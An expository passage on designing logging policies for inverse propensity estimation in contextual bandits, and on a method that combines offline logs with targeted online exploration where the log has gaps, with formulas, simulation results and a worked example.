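Douglas and colleagues ask which logging policy gives the most accurate inverse propensity estimate of a target policy $\pi_t$. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the designer already knows the success rates, the best choice is

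$$\pi_0(a\mid x)\propto\pi_t(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(x,a)}.$$

The designer often has several possible targets in mind. The formula then replaces $\pi_t(a\mid x)$ with the square root of the average of $\pi_t(a\mid x)^2$, which gives unlikely targets more weight than their probability alone would. In the running example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the firm will want to evaluate "always choose A" and a 1% chance that it will want to evaluate "always choose B". The formula gives B a propensity of about 0.08, which is 40 times its propensity in the log. If the two targets are equally likely, B's propensity is 0.46. These propensities minimize estimation error but don't account for the reward lost while collecting the data.

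If the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best worst-case result. Designers usually know more than that, and uniform logging can then waste most of the data. In one simulation with 10,000 actions, the target policy chose uniformly among the ten best. Logging 1,000 records with a policy that chose among the ten actions with the highest rough reward estimates gave about the same accuracy as logging 100,000 records uniformly.

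Douglas and colleagues then varied the logging policy from fully greedy to uniform. There were 100,000 actions, and the target chose equally among 200 with high estimated rewards. They compared three kinds of logging policy:

- **Top-k:** chooses equally among the $k$ actions with the highest estimates.
- **Power:** makes each probability proportional to the estimate raised to some power.
- **Softmax:** makes each probability proportional to an exponential function of the estimate.

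The table gives the root-mean-square error at the best setting of each.

| Logging policy | Error with 1,000 records | Error with 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.0063 | 0.00023 |
| Power | 0.0071 | 0.00023 |
| Softmax | 0.044 | 0.0016 |

The best value of $k$ was 181 for the small log and 249 for the large one, both close to the target's 200 actions and far from either extreme. As the softmax and power policies became almost greedy, their errors grew without limit, because some of the target's actions had tiny propensities. Top-k avoids this by leaving some actions out, but that causes a bias that more data can't remove. When the target is unknown, Douglas and colleagues recommend a moderately greedy policy over a fully greedy one.

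Leaving an action out can reduce the error even in the running example. Douglas and colleagues show that including an action is certain to help if its propensity is above

$$\frac{1}{\mu(x,a)\,\big(n\Pr(x)+1\big)},$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is the probability of the situation. For B in a log of 1,000 records, this is about 0.0025, slightly above its actual propensity of 0.002. The estimate of "always choose B" has a root-mean-square error of 0.45 with the two or so records of B, and 0.40 if the logging policy never chooses B and the estimate is always 0. However, an estimate that is always 0 is useless for deciding between A and B. For this reason, Douglas and colleagues require the logging policy to cover the target's actions when they derive the optimal designs.

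### Exploring only where the log has gaps

A system that can run new trials can limit them to actions the log doesn't cover well. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes such a method. The learner keeps a fixed reward estimate from the log for each well-covered action and an optimistic estimate for each of the rest. In each new situation, it picks the action with the highest estimate. If that action is well covered, the learner relies on the fixed estimate and doesn't need a new result. Otherwise, it tries the action and updates the estimate.

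With $K$ actions, of which $m$ are well covered, the cumulative regret over $T$ situations is at most proportional to

$$\epsilon\,(T-T')+\sqrt{(K-m)\,T'},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $T'$ is the number of online trials and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimates from the log. The first term is the price of relying on the log. It grows steadily if those estimates are wrong, because the learner never corrects them. The second term is the cost of learning about the remaining actions.

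A second version of the method also skips a trial if the log already contains a good enough result for the same situation. In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of them well covered, this version needed about 20% as many trials as a fully online learner. But the estimates for the well-covered actions were the true values plus small errors, so the test doesn't show how well the learner could estimate those values from a real log.

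On three classification datasets, where the learner did have to estimate rewards from the log, the first version was about as accurate as fully online learning. The second version had the lowest error rates and policy restriction had the highest, but policy restriction used no online data, so the comparison mainly shows the value of new trials.

In the running example, the log already has enough data to estimate A's value precisely, so all the new trials can go to B. A fully online learner would have to try A as well.
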